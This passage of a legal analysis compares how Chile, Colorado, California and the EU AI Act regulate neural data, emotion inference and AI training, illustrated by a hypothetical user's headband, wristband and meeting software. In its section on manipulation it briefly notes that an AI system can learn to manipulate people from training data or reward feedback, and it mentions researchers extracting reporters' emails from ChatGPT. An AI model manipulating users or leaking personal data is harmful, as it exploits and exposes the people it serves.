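The rules for the last two categories, health and biological data, are very strict. Even with consent, a company may process such data only for purposes that special health laws provide for. The law also forbids processing these data when they were collected at work, at school or for insurance, unless another law expressly allows it. If brain recordings counted as biological data, an employer who made staff wear EEG headsets would probably break the workplace rule. Every seller of focus headbands might also break the limit on purposes, because training one's concentration is not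 an obvious purpose of health law. A regulator may therefore be reluctant to classify the recordings as biological data. If they fit none of the categories, they are ordinary personal data, and the company can process them on weaker grounds than express consent.

The new law may protect users less than the Emotiv ruling did when companies train AI on their data. It bars companies from using data for purposes other than those they announced, but makes exceptions for compatible purposes and for some uses connected with a contract. A headband company would surely argue that improving its decoder is compatible with running it. The law also states that irreversibly anonymised data are no longer personal data. Emotiv made much the same argument in 2023. The judges avoided that argument by relying on the separate statute on research, and a future claimant would need to do the same. The right to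 deletion also has an exception for processing necessary for scientific work and for studies in the public interest.

The new law covers inferences much better than the amendment does, because it applies wherever the data came from. Its definition of profiling includes a person's work performance, health, interests and behaviour, which should cover Dana's meeting software. If her employer refused her a promotion based only on the software's output, she could object to the decision, subject to exceptions for contracts, express consent and legal authorisation. The employer would owe her an explanation in every such case. The right to object would be harder to use if a manager read the mood report and then made his own decision.

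The law also gives people a right to object to processing solely for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. Dana could use it to stop her headband company from timing advertisements to a low focus score. It is an opt-out right, so she would first have to find out the company was doing it.

### Elsewhere in Latin America

Brazil has followed Chile most closely. The state of Rio Grande do Sul added protection of mental integrity to its constitution in December 2023. A proposed amendment to the federal constitution, introduced the same year, would add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the fundamental rights. It needs three-fifths of the votes in each of two rounds in both houses of Congress. A 2022 bill would define neural data in Brazil's general data protection law, which Chile's Congress did not do in Law 21.719. Neither federal proposal had passed by early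 2025.

Members of Mexico's Congress have proposed constitutional changes on neurorights, and a 2022 Argentine bill would restrict the use of brain imaging as evidence in criminal trials. These too were still proposals in early 2025. The Brazilian amendment is the most relevant to a case like Dana's because it refers to the mind and to algorithms, whereas Chile's refers to brain activity. A court could therefore apply the Brazilian amendment to software that infers her mood from her voice and face.

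## 2024: Colorado and California define neural data

In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data category in their existing privacy statutes, which already set stricter rules for such data. Chile's Congress, by contrast, had put brain activity in the constitution and left the detailed rules for later. Campaigners for the state laws could cite a new audit of the industry by the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs and which sponsored the California bill.

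### The audit of 30 companies

For *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), Genser, Damianos and Yuste examined the privacy terms of 30 companies. They searched the internet for products that recorded neural data and that anyone could buy or pre-order. They excluded medical devices, devices sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. They gathered each company's privacy policy, terms of sale and user agreements, but not documents that covered only its website. From August 2023 they wrote to every company up to three times to ask for any documents they had missed, and eleven replied.

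The team read each document against a fixed list of questions, such as whether customers could delete their data. A researcher marked each answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" and copied the passage that supported it. A second researcher did the same separately, and the team consulted a third when the two disagreed.

The best-known result remains the 29 companies that appeared to have access to neural data without meaningful limits. The counts on other questions were more mixed:

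| Do the company's documents provide for this? | Yes | No | Silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing personal information with third parties | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Selling data | 2 (implied) | 4 | 24 |
| Customers withdrawing consent | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Customers deleting data | 14 | 0 | 16 |

In the audit's summary figures, Genser and colleagues count silence as permission. They add the nine unclear companies to the 20 that allow sharing and conclude that 29 "can and may" transfer data to third parties. Their figure of more than 85 percent for sales likewise adds 24 silent companies to two others. These figures fairly describe what the companies have left themselves free to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies actually do. Most of the sharing that companies described was with service providers, such as firms that run databases or analytics.

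Policies can also differ from practice in either direction. The one company without access was g.tec medical engineering, whose Unicorn headset sends recordings to the buyer's own computer. The team learned this from an email, not from the company's documents. BrainCo stated in its FocusCalm policy that EEG data stayed on the customer's phone and that the app erased them after each use, yet the audit still counted it among the 29 companies with access. A Chinese primary school reportedly used 50 of BrainCo's headbands to monitor pupils' concentration, and the full data went to the company's server. BrainCo replied that the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it.

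Genser and colleagues analysed only documents and make no claims about companies' intentions. Their audit gives each company equal weight, regardless of how many customers it has.

The firmest finding by Genser and colleagues is that only 13 companies mentioned neural data at all and eight had no policy covering anything beyond their website, which limits what buyers can learn. The companies that did address neural data disagreed on basic points. Healium listed EEG as personal data that can identify someone by itself, while Emotiv took the opposite view. Genser and colleagues also estimated, without giving a source, that a typical device might need only about one ten-thousandth of the data it records to function. If that is roughly right, companies hold a large surplus that they could use to train new decoders.

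### Colorado's definition and its identification clause

Colorado acted first with the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), which amended the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute, effective August 2024. The bill's opening declaration matches passages of the audit almost word for word. Legislators found that collecting neural data always involves involuntary disclosure, the concern Ienca and Andorno raised in 2017.

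The act defines neural data as information that comes from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" and "can be processed by or with the assistance of a device". This broad definition includes the peripheral nerves, so it could cover Dana's wristband as well as her headband. It has no exception for particular body signals.

Colorado's list of sensitive data covers neural data only as part of biological data, a new category for data from measuring or analysing a person's body, including its "neural properties". The definition ends by stating that biological data "includes neural data". This placement creates a difficulty because data belong to the category only if a company uses them or intends to use them, "singly or in combination with other personal data, for identification purposes".

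Dana's headband company already knows who she is from her account, so it has no reason to identify her by her brainwaves. If neural data must meet the identification test like other biological data, her recordings are not sensitive and get the same basic protection as her other non-sensitive data. Victory concludes that the Colorado law may cover few or no uses of consumer neural data. Even Genser and colleagues, who want such laws, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet used current EEG systems to identify people, although laboratory studies had shown that it was possible.

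There is a reasonable counterargument that the law covers neural data regardless of purpose. The definition of biological data already mentions neural properties and activities, so its final sentence would otherwise add nothing, and courts usually try to give every sentence in a statute some effect. The opening declaration also lists biological data and neural data as separate additions and attaches the identification clause only to biological data. But a declaration of purpose is not an operative rule, and "includes" normally introduces examples that fit the definition before it.

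The legislature could easily have avoided the problem by using the test in Colorado's older category of genetic and biometric data. That category covers data that "may be processed" to identify someone, so it depends on how the data could be used. Neural data would presumably have met this test, because legislators had just declared that neural data may always link back to a person. The test for biological data depends instead on how the company uses the data or intends to use them.

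The narrow reading probably fits the enacted text better, although the legislators probably wanted something closer to the broad one. Until a court decides, cautious companies have good reason to treat neural data as sensitive, but others can reasonably argue that they do not have to.

### Consent and inferences in Colorado

The main consequence of classifying data as sensitive in Colorado is that companies need opt-in consent to process it. The consumer must first agree through a clear, affirmative act, and the agreement must be freely given, specific and informed. Accepting general terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through "dark patterns", which are screens designed to steer people into a choice. Chile's Supreme Court reached a similar rule for research in 2023 by borrowing from a separate statute. Colorado also requires companies to carry out a data protection assessment,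 which, according to the Council of State Governments (CSG), records the benefits, the risks and the controls in place.

An earlier Colorado rule may matter more for AI than the neural data law. In 2023, the state attorney general adopted regulations that cover "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's race or ethnicity, religion, mental or physical health condition, sex life or sexual orientation, or citizenship. For example, a company might infer from location records that a person visits a mosque and is therefore Muslim. The company needs consent for the inference even if the underlying data are not sensitive.

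An exception applies to people over 13 if the purpose is obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes both the data and the inference within 24 hours, shares neither with anyone else, and uses them only for the purpose it disclosed. Few commercial products that build up a history of their users could meet the deletion condition.

This rule applies whatever the source of the data, so the dispute over the identification clause doesn't affect it. If Dana's headband company used her focus scores to flag probable ADHD, it would need her consent on either reading of the 2024 act. An app that inferred depression from the way she types would need it too. But the rule covers only a fixed list of conclusions, which includes health conditions but not boredom, irritation, tiredness or unusual openness to an advertisement. Colorado therefore regulates software that in effect diagnoses people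 much more strictly than software that infers their moods.

### California's definition and its exclusion

California's SB 1223 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024), and it took effect on 1 January 2025. It lists neural data directly as sensitive personal information, with no equivalent of Colorado's identification clause. The bill defines neural data as information that comes from "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and is "not inferred from nonneural information".

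The exclusion was in the version that reached the Assembly in summer 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that without the clause, any measurement of a person might count as sensitive, the same problem of breadth that Victory describes. The committee then had to decide where the nervous system stops. Instruments rarely measure neurons directly, so it treated the electrical, chemical and metabolic effects of neurons on their immediate surroundings as neural, which covers both EEG and fMRI. It treated effects further downstream, such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate, as nonneural.

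The definition seems to cover a focus score. The clause excludes only what a company infers from nonneural information, which implies that inferences from neural information still count. A mood that software infers from Dana's face falls outside the definition.

This limit conflicts with the reasons for the bill. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) recommended that the California Privacy Protection Agency support it, warning that measurements of brain activity could be used to infer people's emotions and state of mind. SB 1223 addresses that danger only when the inference starts from a nerve signal. The committee was right to worry about covering everything, but a legislature could also have limited the law by listing the conclusions that need protection, as Colorado's inference rules do.

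### The right to limit

California does not require companies to get consent before they use an adult's neural data. Under the state's right to limit, a consumer can tell a business to use her sensitive information only as needed to provide what an average customer would expect from the product. The business must comply within 15 business days and wait at least 12 months before asking her to change her mind.

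The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set out when consumers' right to limit the use of their sensitive information does not apply. One exception, set by the statute itself, covers information that a business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer. The regulations give the example of a website with a search box for health articles. The site can use the search terms to find articles without offering a right to limit, as long as it does not infer characteristics about the person searching.

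Whether the right covers a neural recording therefore depends on what a company does with it. A business that uses EEG only to move a cursor does not have to offer the right, but one that analyses EEG to estimate how anxious its customers are must offer it, unless they bought anxiety tracking.

Training probably falls outside the right in most cases. A company that trains a decoder on Dana's recordings may learn nothing about Dana, so it can argue that it was not inferring her characteristics. Its stronger defence is that the regulations exempt uses that improve, upgrade or enhance a service or device that the business owns, makes or controls. Their example is a car rental company that checks its text recognition software against customers' driving licences. Developing a better focus decoder for the same headband looks similar, but the use must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

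The regulations set a firmer limit in their rules on purpose. A business must get consent before it uses personal information in ways that a consumer would not reasonably expect and that are incompatible with the context of collection. The agency contrasts repairing faults in a service the customer asked for, which is closely linked to her expectations, with using files from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Under these rules, a headband company could probably refine its focus score without asking, but it would need consent to use the same recordings to build a tool that predicts which advertisements people will like. The rules cover all personal information, so SB 1223 adds little to them.

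### Inferences and models as personal information

Conclusions that fall outside the definition of neural data still have some protection. The CCPA counts any inference a business draws to profile someone as personal information, including inferences about her psychological trends, attitudes and abilities. A mood report about Dana is therefore ordinary personal information. She can ask to see it and correct it, and can stop a business from selling it, but she has no right to limit its use.

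Dana's right to deletion is less certain. Under the regulations, a deletion request covers information that the business has collected "from the consumer", while an access request covers information collected "about the consumer". A company could argue that it produced the mood report itself and never collected it from Dana. On that reading, it would have to show her the report but could refuse to delete it.

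Newsom signed a second amendment, AB 1008, on the same day as SB 1223. Under AB 1008, personal information can exist in many formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Mahoney wrote in a separate memo that this restated existing law. The concern was with chatbots, as researchers at Indiana University had got ChatGPT to produce the names and email addresses of *New York Times* reporters. Mahoney argued in the memo that people keep their rights to see, correct and delete such information if a model contains it.

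Industry groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, objected that an AI system is not a format for personal information in the way a paper document or a video file is, and that the bill did not define AI systems. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, also found ambiguities in the bill's text, which was written with large language models (LLMs) in mind.

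AB 1008 is hard to apply to a brain decoder. A language model may repeat a sentence about someone from its training data, but a focus decoder only scores the person wearing the headband. That score is personal information about the wearer, not about the people whose recordings trained the model, so a former customer who wanted her contribution removed from the decoder would have a weak case.

A decoder calibrated to Dana is different. Its parameters reflect how her brain signals behave, and the company stores it with her account, so the information can reasonably be linked to her. She would have a good argument that a deletion request covers it. AB 1008 may therefore help Dana with her personal copy of a model but do very little about the general model that the company sells to everybody else.

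### What California requires of companies that train models

The agency's March 2024 draft rules would have let consumers opt out of the use of their personal information to train automated decision-making technology. Mahoney's memo on AB 1008 cited this right as evidence that the agency was already dealing with AI training. The final regulations, in force since January 2026, omit this right. The agency also removed references to artificial intelligence, though it maintains that the rules still cover personal information that AI processes.

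Businesses must still assess risks before processing begins. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, this duty applies if they process sensitive personal information, which now includes neural data, or infer traits such as ability or behaviour from systematic observation of employees. According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, it also applies to training models that make significant decisions about people, recognise faces or emotions, or profile people by their bodies.

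The last of these is broad. The agency defines physical or biological profiling to include automated analysis of vocal intonation, facial expression and gesture, for example to infer emotion. It defines training to include adjusting an algorithm's parameters and repeatedly revising the datasets that go into it. So a company that trains a mood classifier on faces must assess the risks, even though it uses no neural data. This is the only place where California's rules from this period treat inferring mental states from faces roughly the same as inferring them from brain activity.

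In the assessment, a company has to identify its purpose, the minimum information it needs, how long it will keep the information and the possible harms, which may include anxiety or a feeling of violation. It cannot give its purpose as "to improve our services", although improving a product is an accepted reason for refusing a request to limit. The regulations' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

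But the company does the weighing itself. Consumers have no right to see the result, and the agency sees a full report only if it asks for one. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. The assessment requirement seems likely to improve companies' records of AI training but to stop fairly little of it.

Separate rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. They require businesses to give notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out when they use technology to make significant decisions, such as those about hiring, pay, promotion or credit, without real human involvement. The agency expressly excluded advertising from the definition of a significant decision.

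### Dana's three products under the two laws

The table covers the case where Dana lives in the state concerned and each company is large enough for the law to apply. The Colorado entry marked "if sensitive" depends on the broad reading of the 2024 act, under which all neural data is sensitive.

| Product | Question | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headband | Inference | Consent if sensitive; otherwise only for health inferences | Covered, but the focus score is the expected service |
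| | Training | Consent if sensitive | Risk assessment; consent only for unexpected uses |
| | Persuasion | Consent if sensitive | Right to limit probably applies |
| Wristband | Inference | Consent if sensitive | Doubtful |
| | Training | Consent if sensitive | Weak, as for the headband |
| | Persuasion | Consent if sensitive | Only if muscle signals are neural data |
| Meeting software | Inference | Not covered at work | Ordinary personal information |
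| | Training | Not covered at work | Risk assessment |
| | Persuasion | Not covered at work | Opt-out from sale and sharing |

The states' rules for the headband differ most clearly on advertising. Suppose the company shows Dana an offer in its app whenever her focus drops. Under the broad reading of Colorado's law, it needs her consent first. Under the narrow reading she has little protection, because Colorado's right to opt out of targeted advertising applies to profiles built from activity on other companies' sites and apps, and this company is using its own data.

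In California the offer is not part of the service she expected, and the exception for short-term advertising covers only advertisements that are not personalised. The company should therefore let her stop it. A company that keeps a record of when she tends to tire would find it difficult to argue that a brief lapse of attention is not one of her "characteristics", a word that the regulations do not define.

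A wristband that reads nerve commands through the muscles could fall on either side of California's boundary between neural and nonneural information. The Assembly committee listed motor activity among the nonneural effects, which suggests that the signal is excluded. But in the same analysis the committee cited Facebook's purchase of a wristband company as an example of consumer neurotechnology, and SB 1223 expressly covers the peripheral nervous system.

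Whether the signals count as neural data would make little difference in daily use. A pinch that starts the music is hardly a characteristic of Dana, and she bought the device so that it would recognise such gestures. If she sends Meta her recordings with a bug report, the company can rely on the exception for improving its own products. The classification would matter if Meta began to look for tremor or fatigue in the same signals. It would then be inferring something about her, and she could limit that use only if the signals were neural data.

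Colorado's law excludes employees, so it does not cover Dana's meeting software. If she used similar software in her private life, Colorado would require consent only for inferences on the protected list, such as that she probably has depression.

California's law does apply. From 2027, if her employer let the software set her bonus without human involvement, it would have to tell her beforehand and, in most cases, let her opt out. The employer could avoid these duties by giving the decision to a manager who knows how to interpret the mood report, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it. That may protect her if the manager takes the job seriously, but the mood report would still be part of the decision.

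The software's supplier has considerable freedom to train on Dana's meetings. Under the regulations, a service provider may use a client's data internally to build or improve the service, even if the contract does not mention it. The agency's example is an email marketing firm that studies how one client's customers respond to messages and then offers the improved service to everyone. By analogy, a mood classifier trained on Dana's face could then be used to assess the staff of other companies. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, the duty to assess risks also applies when a business allows others to train emotion recognition on its data. Dana's employer would therefore have to write a risk assessment, but would not need her permission.

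### Enforcement

Colorado's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the state's privacy act, but individuals cannot sue under it. In California, individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

California's regulator has been active, though its best-documented early cases concern ordinary consumer data. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) covers a settlement with Tractor Supply, a retail chain, that did not involve neural data. At the agency's board meeting, staff said they had hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress, many against businesses that did not yet know they were targets. These could include an inquiry into a neurotechnology company.

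By 1 April 2028, businesses must report to the agency on the risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027 and indicate which categories of sensitive information, such as neural data, were involved. For the first time, a regulator will have a list of companies that acknowledge processing neural data, which should help the agency decide which companies to examine. The list will not include firms below the CCPA's size thresholds, as Neurable said it was in 2024.

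## 2024 to 2026: the EU AI Act on emotion recognition and manipulation

Colorado and California protect neural data as a type of data. The European Union's AI Act regulates what AI systems do and has no category for neural data. It became law in 2024 and applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market ("providers") and to organisations that use them ("deployers"). The Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Four of the bans concern the mind. They cover inferring emotions at work or in education, harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, and using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions.

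These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which explain each ban with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on how to interpret the bans. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, yet it interprets key terms such as "emotion" and "workplace" broadly.

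### What the Act means by emotion recognition

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing and relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law also requires that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Colorado's law may not cover Dana's headband because the company does not use her brainwaves to identify her, but the AI Act's definition does not require identification.

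The European Commission lists EEG as a behavioural biometric, alongside gait, eye movements and heartbeats. A recording from an EEG headband therefore counts as biometric data once software has processed it and the company can link it to the wearer. The headband is an emotion recognition system if the software infers emotions, such as how anxious the wearer is, but not if it only works out when they fell asleep.

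Text alone does not count as biometric data, because the meaning of a sentence is not a bodily or behavioural characteristic of its writer. The way a person types does count, so the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers software that infers irritation from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not software that looks for it only in the text of their messages. Transcribed speech is harder to classify, because a voice is biometric but a supplier could convert a call to text, discard the audio and analyse only the words. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but their reasoning would give the supplier a good argument that the definition no longer applies.

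Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission adds that a company cannot avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system goes on to infer an emotion, such as happiness. The Commission also treats software that infers students' interest and attention as covered, even though attention is not on the recital's list, so a focus score like Dana's would be covered too. A company could contest this, since concentration is not obviously an emotion.

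Pain and fatigue fall outside the definition of emotion recognition because Recital 18 classes them as physical states. The legislators had in mind systems that warn tired pilots and drivers. The exclusion is hard to apply to brain signals, because a drop in a focus score might mean that the wearer is tired or bored. A supplier can avoid the emotion rules by reporting the drop as fatigue instead of boredom, so suppliers have a reason to call it fatigue.

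### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if an employee consents, whereas Colorado allows companies to process a consumer's neural data with her consent.

The ban refers to AI systems that infer emotions. Its text does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". The European Commission adds the biometric condition to keep the ban consistent with the rest of the Act. The ban therefore leaves employers free to analyse emotions in what employees write only under the Commission's interpretation, and a court could decide that it covers text as well. The Commission's general preference for narrow readings makes that less likely.

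The Commission's examples mostly turn on whose emotions the system infers and who sees the result:

| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger | Tracking customers' anger |
| Supermarket | Tracking whether staff are happy | Spotting suspicious customers, if the cameras do not track staff |
| Online exam | Detecting students' anxiety | Following their gaze to catch cheating |
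| Language course | An emotion-sensing app that a school requires | The same app, used privately |
| Staff training | Results that can affect promotion | Results that only help the trainee |

The ban covers physical and virtual workplaces, and it protects job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. In an example that fits Dana's meeting software almost exactly, the European Commission considers that the Act bans systems that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams by inferring emotions from voice and images in video calls, even when the aim is to prevent conflict.

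The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and an employer cannot rely on this exception to look for burnout or depression among staff. Safety means the protection of life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where these create a specific danger, for instance around hazardous chemicals, but may not reuse the data to judge performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

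Member states may give workers stronger protection than the Act does, and the EU has done so itself for people who work through online platforms, such as delivery riders. A 2024 directive that applies from December 2026 bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The rule is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers a rider's text messages.

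### Can software read emotions from faces and bodies?

One reason the Act gives for these rules is the weak science behind emotion recognition. Recital 44 cites its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The European Commission refers to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues that examined whether facial movements reveal emotions.

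When scowling is used as a sign of anger, reliability is how often angry people scowl, specificity is how often a scowl means anger rather than, say, concentration, and generalisability is whether the pattern holds in other cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues concluded that no one can confidently infer an emotion from a face alone, because people express the same emotion in too many ways and use the same expression for too many purposes.

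The same problem affects software through its training data. Developers often label photographs by asking people which emotion they see. A classifier trained on these labels learns which faces observers would call angry, and it can score well on a test labeled the same way without detecting whether anyone was angry. Developers of focus decoders have a similar problem with the measures they use in place of attention.

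The 2019 review is weaker evidence about Dana's products than about a camera that reads faces. Her headband records brain activity, and her meeting software combines her face with her voice and words, which could in principle remove some of the ambiguity. The evidence on brain signals is also modest. The European Commission quotes a 2022 magazine article on workplace EEG, according to which patterns of brain activity "can be broadly correlated" with states such as stress and focus. A broad correlation does not show that a device can reliably detect one worker's mood on a given afternoon. In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, wrote in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could potentially infer hidden mental states, but that many of the capabilities it discussed were still unevenly developed.

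Recital 44 also relies on the imbalance of power between employers and staff and between schools and students, so the ban does not depend on the outcome of this debate. More accurate software would be less likely to harm Dana by falsely reporting that she is hostile, but it would reveal more of what she chose not to tell her employer.

The limits of the Act's ban on emotion recognition make more sense as a response to unequal power than to unreliable technology. Employees often lack the freedom to leave that customers usually have. An unreliable classifier is just as unreliable in a shop, where the Act allows it, and an error may matter more in a safety system, which the Act exempts.

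### What a regulator must prove to show manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) is the Act's main rule on persuasion. Besides showing that someone sold or used the AI system, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
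3. As a result, she takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. They include images shown too briefly to notice, like the stimuli in the neuromarketing tests that worried Ienca and Andorno in 2017. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, and may count even if the person notices them but cannot resist them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission does not require that any human intended the result, because a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data or from reward feedback.

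Regulators can establish distortion by showing that a technique was likely to change behaviour, without proving that it did. They normally assess this by the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. Where a system tailors its influence to one person, the European Commission accepts that a regulator may consider the effect on that person instead. This matters for neural data because an offer timed to one person's focus score might have no effect on the average customer.

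Recital 29 of the AI Act lists brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. The European Commission gives the example of a game played through a headset that detects brain activity. AI secretly trains the player's brain so that the system can infer private facts, such as bank information, from her neural data. This closely resembles a 2012 experiment in which Martinovic and colleagues guessed students' banks from their brain responses.

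The example does not fit Article 5(1)(a) well. The article applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and a player whose brain signals reveal her bank has not made a decision. A regulator might argue that she would have stopped playing had she known. The leak itself looks more like a breach of data protection law than manipulation. The Commission adds that the ban does not target brain interfaces in general if their makers design them safely and respect users' privacy and autonomy.

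### The harm threshold

Most disputes over advertising would probably depend on how harmful it is. The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It weighs the harm's severity, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, as well as the number and vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify, but the harm from a companion app that fosters dependence and raises the risk of suicide would.

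Suppose a company that sells focus-tracking headbands waits until a user's focus score falls, then offers her a €40 upgrade. The European Commission gives a very similar example of manipulation, in which an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit manipulation without significant harm. An unwanted €40 purchase is unlikely to cause that much harm, though an expensive loan offered at the same moment might.

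A company could also take small sums from many people. The Commission treats wider harm as a reason to find a breach, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. On that reading, taking €40 from each of a million customers would probably not be a breach. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids misleading and aggressive selling, does not require significant harm, so it is likely to be the more useful law for ordinary advertising to headband users.

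The European Group on Ethics is concerned about systems that adapt to a user and shape her thinking through continuous feedback. Article 5(1)(a) covers a single bad purchase more clearly than this kind of influence, because it requires a distorted decision that leads to harm. The European Commission partly addresses this by taking cumulative effects and addiction-like behaviour into account.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion largely by whether people know what is happening and can choose freely. It accepts even subliminal techniques in a language course if learners understand and agree to them, and it treats openly analysing customers' emotions to give them better support as persuasion. The Commission says persuasion must support free and informed choice. A privacy notice that few customers read would hardly do that, though companies will be tempted to disclose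 emotion-based selling in one and call it transparent.

### Vulnerable people and inferred beliefs

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic position in a way that distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator does not have to show that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Act presumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. The European Commission gives the example of an emotion recognition system that supports people with mental disabilities but also steers them into buying expensive, ineffective products.

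The article protects only certain groups. Loneliness does not qualify someone, because anyone can be lonely, and by the same logic neither does an afternoon slump. Dana would therefore have no claim under this article merely because her headband company targeted her when she was tired. But some focus headbands let users record that they have ADHD. A company that used this information to sell those users costly programmes that did not work could be exploiting a disability, depending on whether the condition was a long-term impairment and how much the customers lost.

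Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that use biometric data to sort people by their race, their political, religious or philosophical beliefs, their union membership, or their sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission mentions a system that infers social media users' politics from their photographs to send them targeted political messages. EEG counts as biometric data, so the ban should also cover brain recordings. Kiesow Cortez (2025), in *Neurotechnology and Privacy*, suggests that a headset that measures focus today might soon allow algorithms to infer political preferences. If that happens, a company could not lawfully sort its EU customers by those preferences, even with their consent.

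The AI Act's list of banned biometric inferences leaves out health, personality and mood. A company may not use brainwaves to sort customers by political opinion, but this article does not stop it from sorting them by how anxious they are. Colorado's rules on sensitive inferences cover health conditions but require only consent.

### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

Emotion recognition outside work and education is usually lawful, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, use training data of adequate quality, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, and biometric systems are the only ones on it that an outside body may have to check for compliance. Providers of some Annex III systems can argue that theirs poses no significant risk, but not if the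 system profiles people, which emotion recognition nearly always does.

Under a simpler duty in Article 50(3), organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. A shop whose advertising screen reads customers' faces has to tell them, but the AI Act does not require it to get their permission. The definition of emotion recognition excludes tiredness, so the duty does not apply to a system that detects only tiredness. A company that timed advertisements for a wearer's most tired moments, as Lyreskog and colleagues feared, would not have to tell her under Article 50(3).

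### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They leave the four bans described above unchanged. From 2 December 2026 they also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). For people in Dana's position, the main loss is that the high-risk duties will start 16 months late.

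| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and in education, manipulation, exploitation and categorisation | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Bans on generating non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
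| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by a year |

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also clarified the grace period, under which a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches an emotion-sensing headset in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Companies and regulators are likely to disagree over whether retraining the decoder counts as a significant change.

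The amendments strengthen enforcement against large AI companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. If the supplier of Dana's meeting software built it on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, while a national authority would still supervise her employer.

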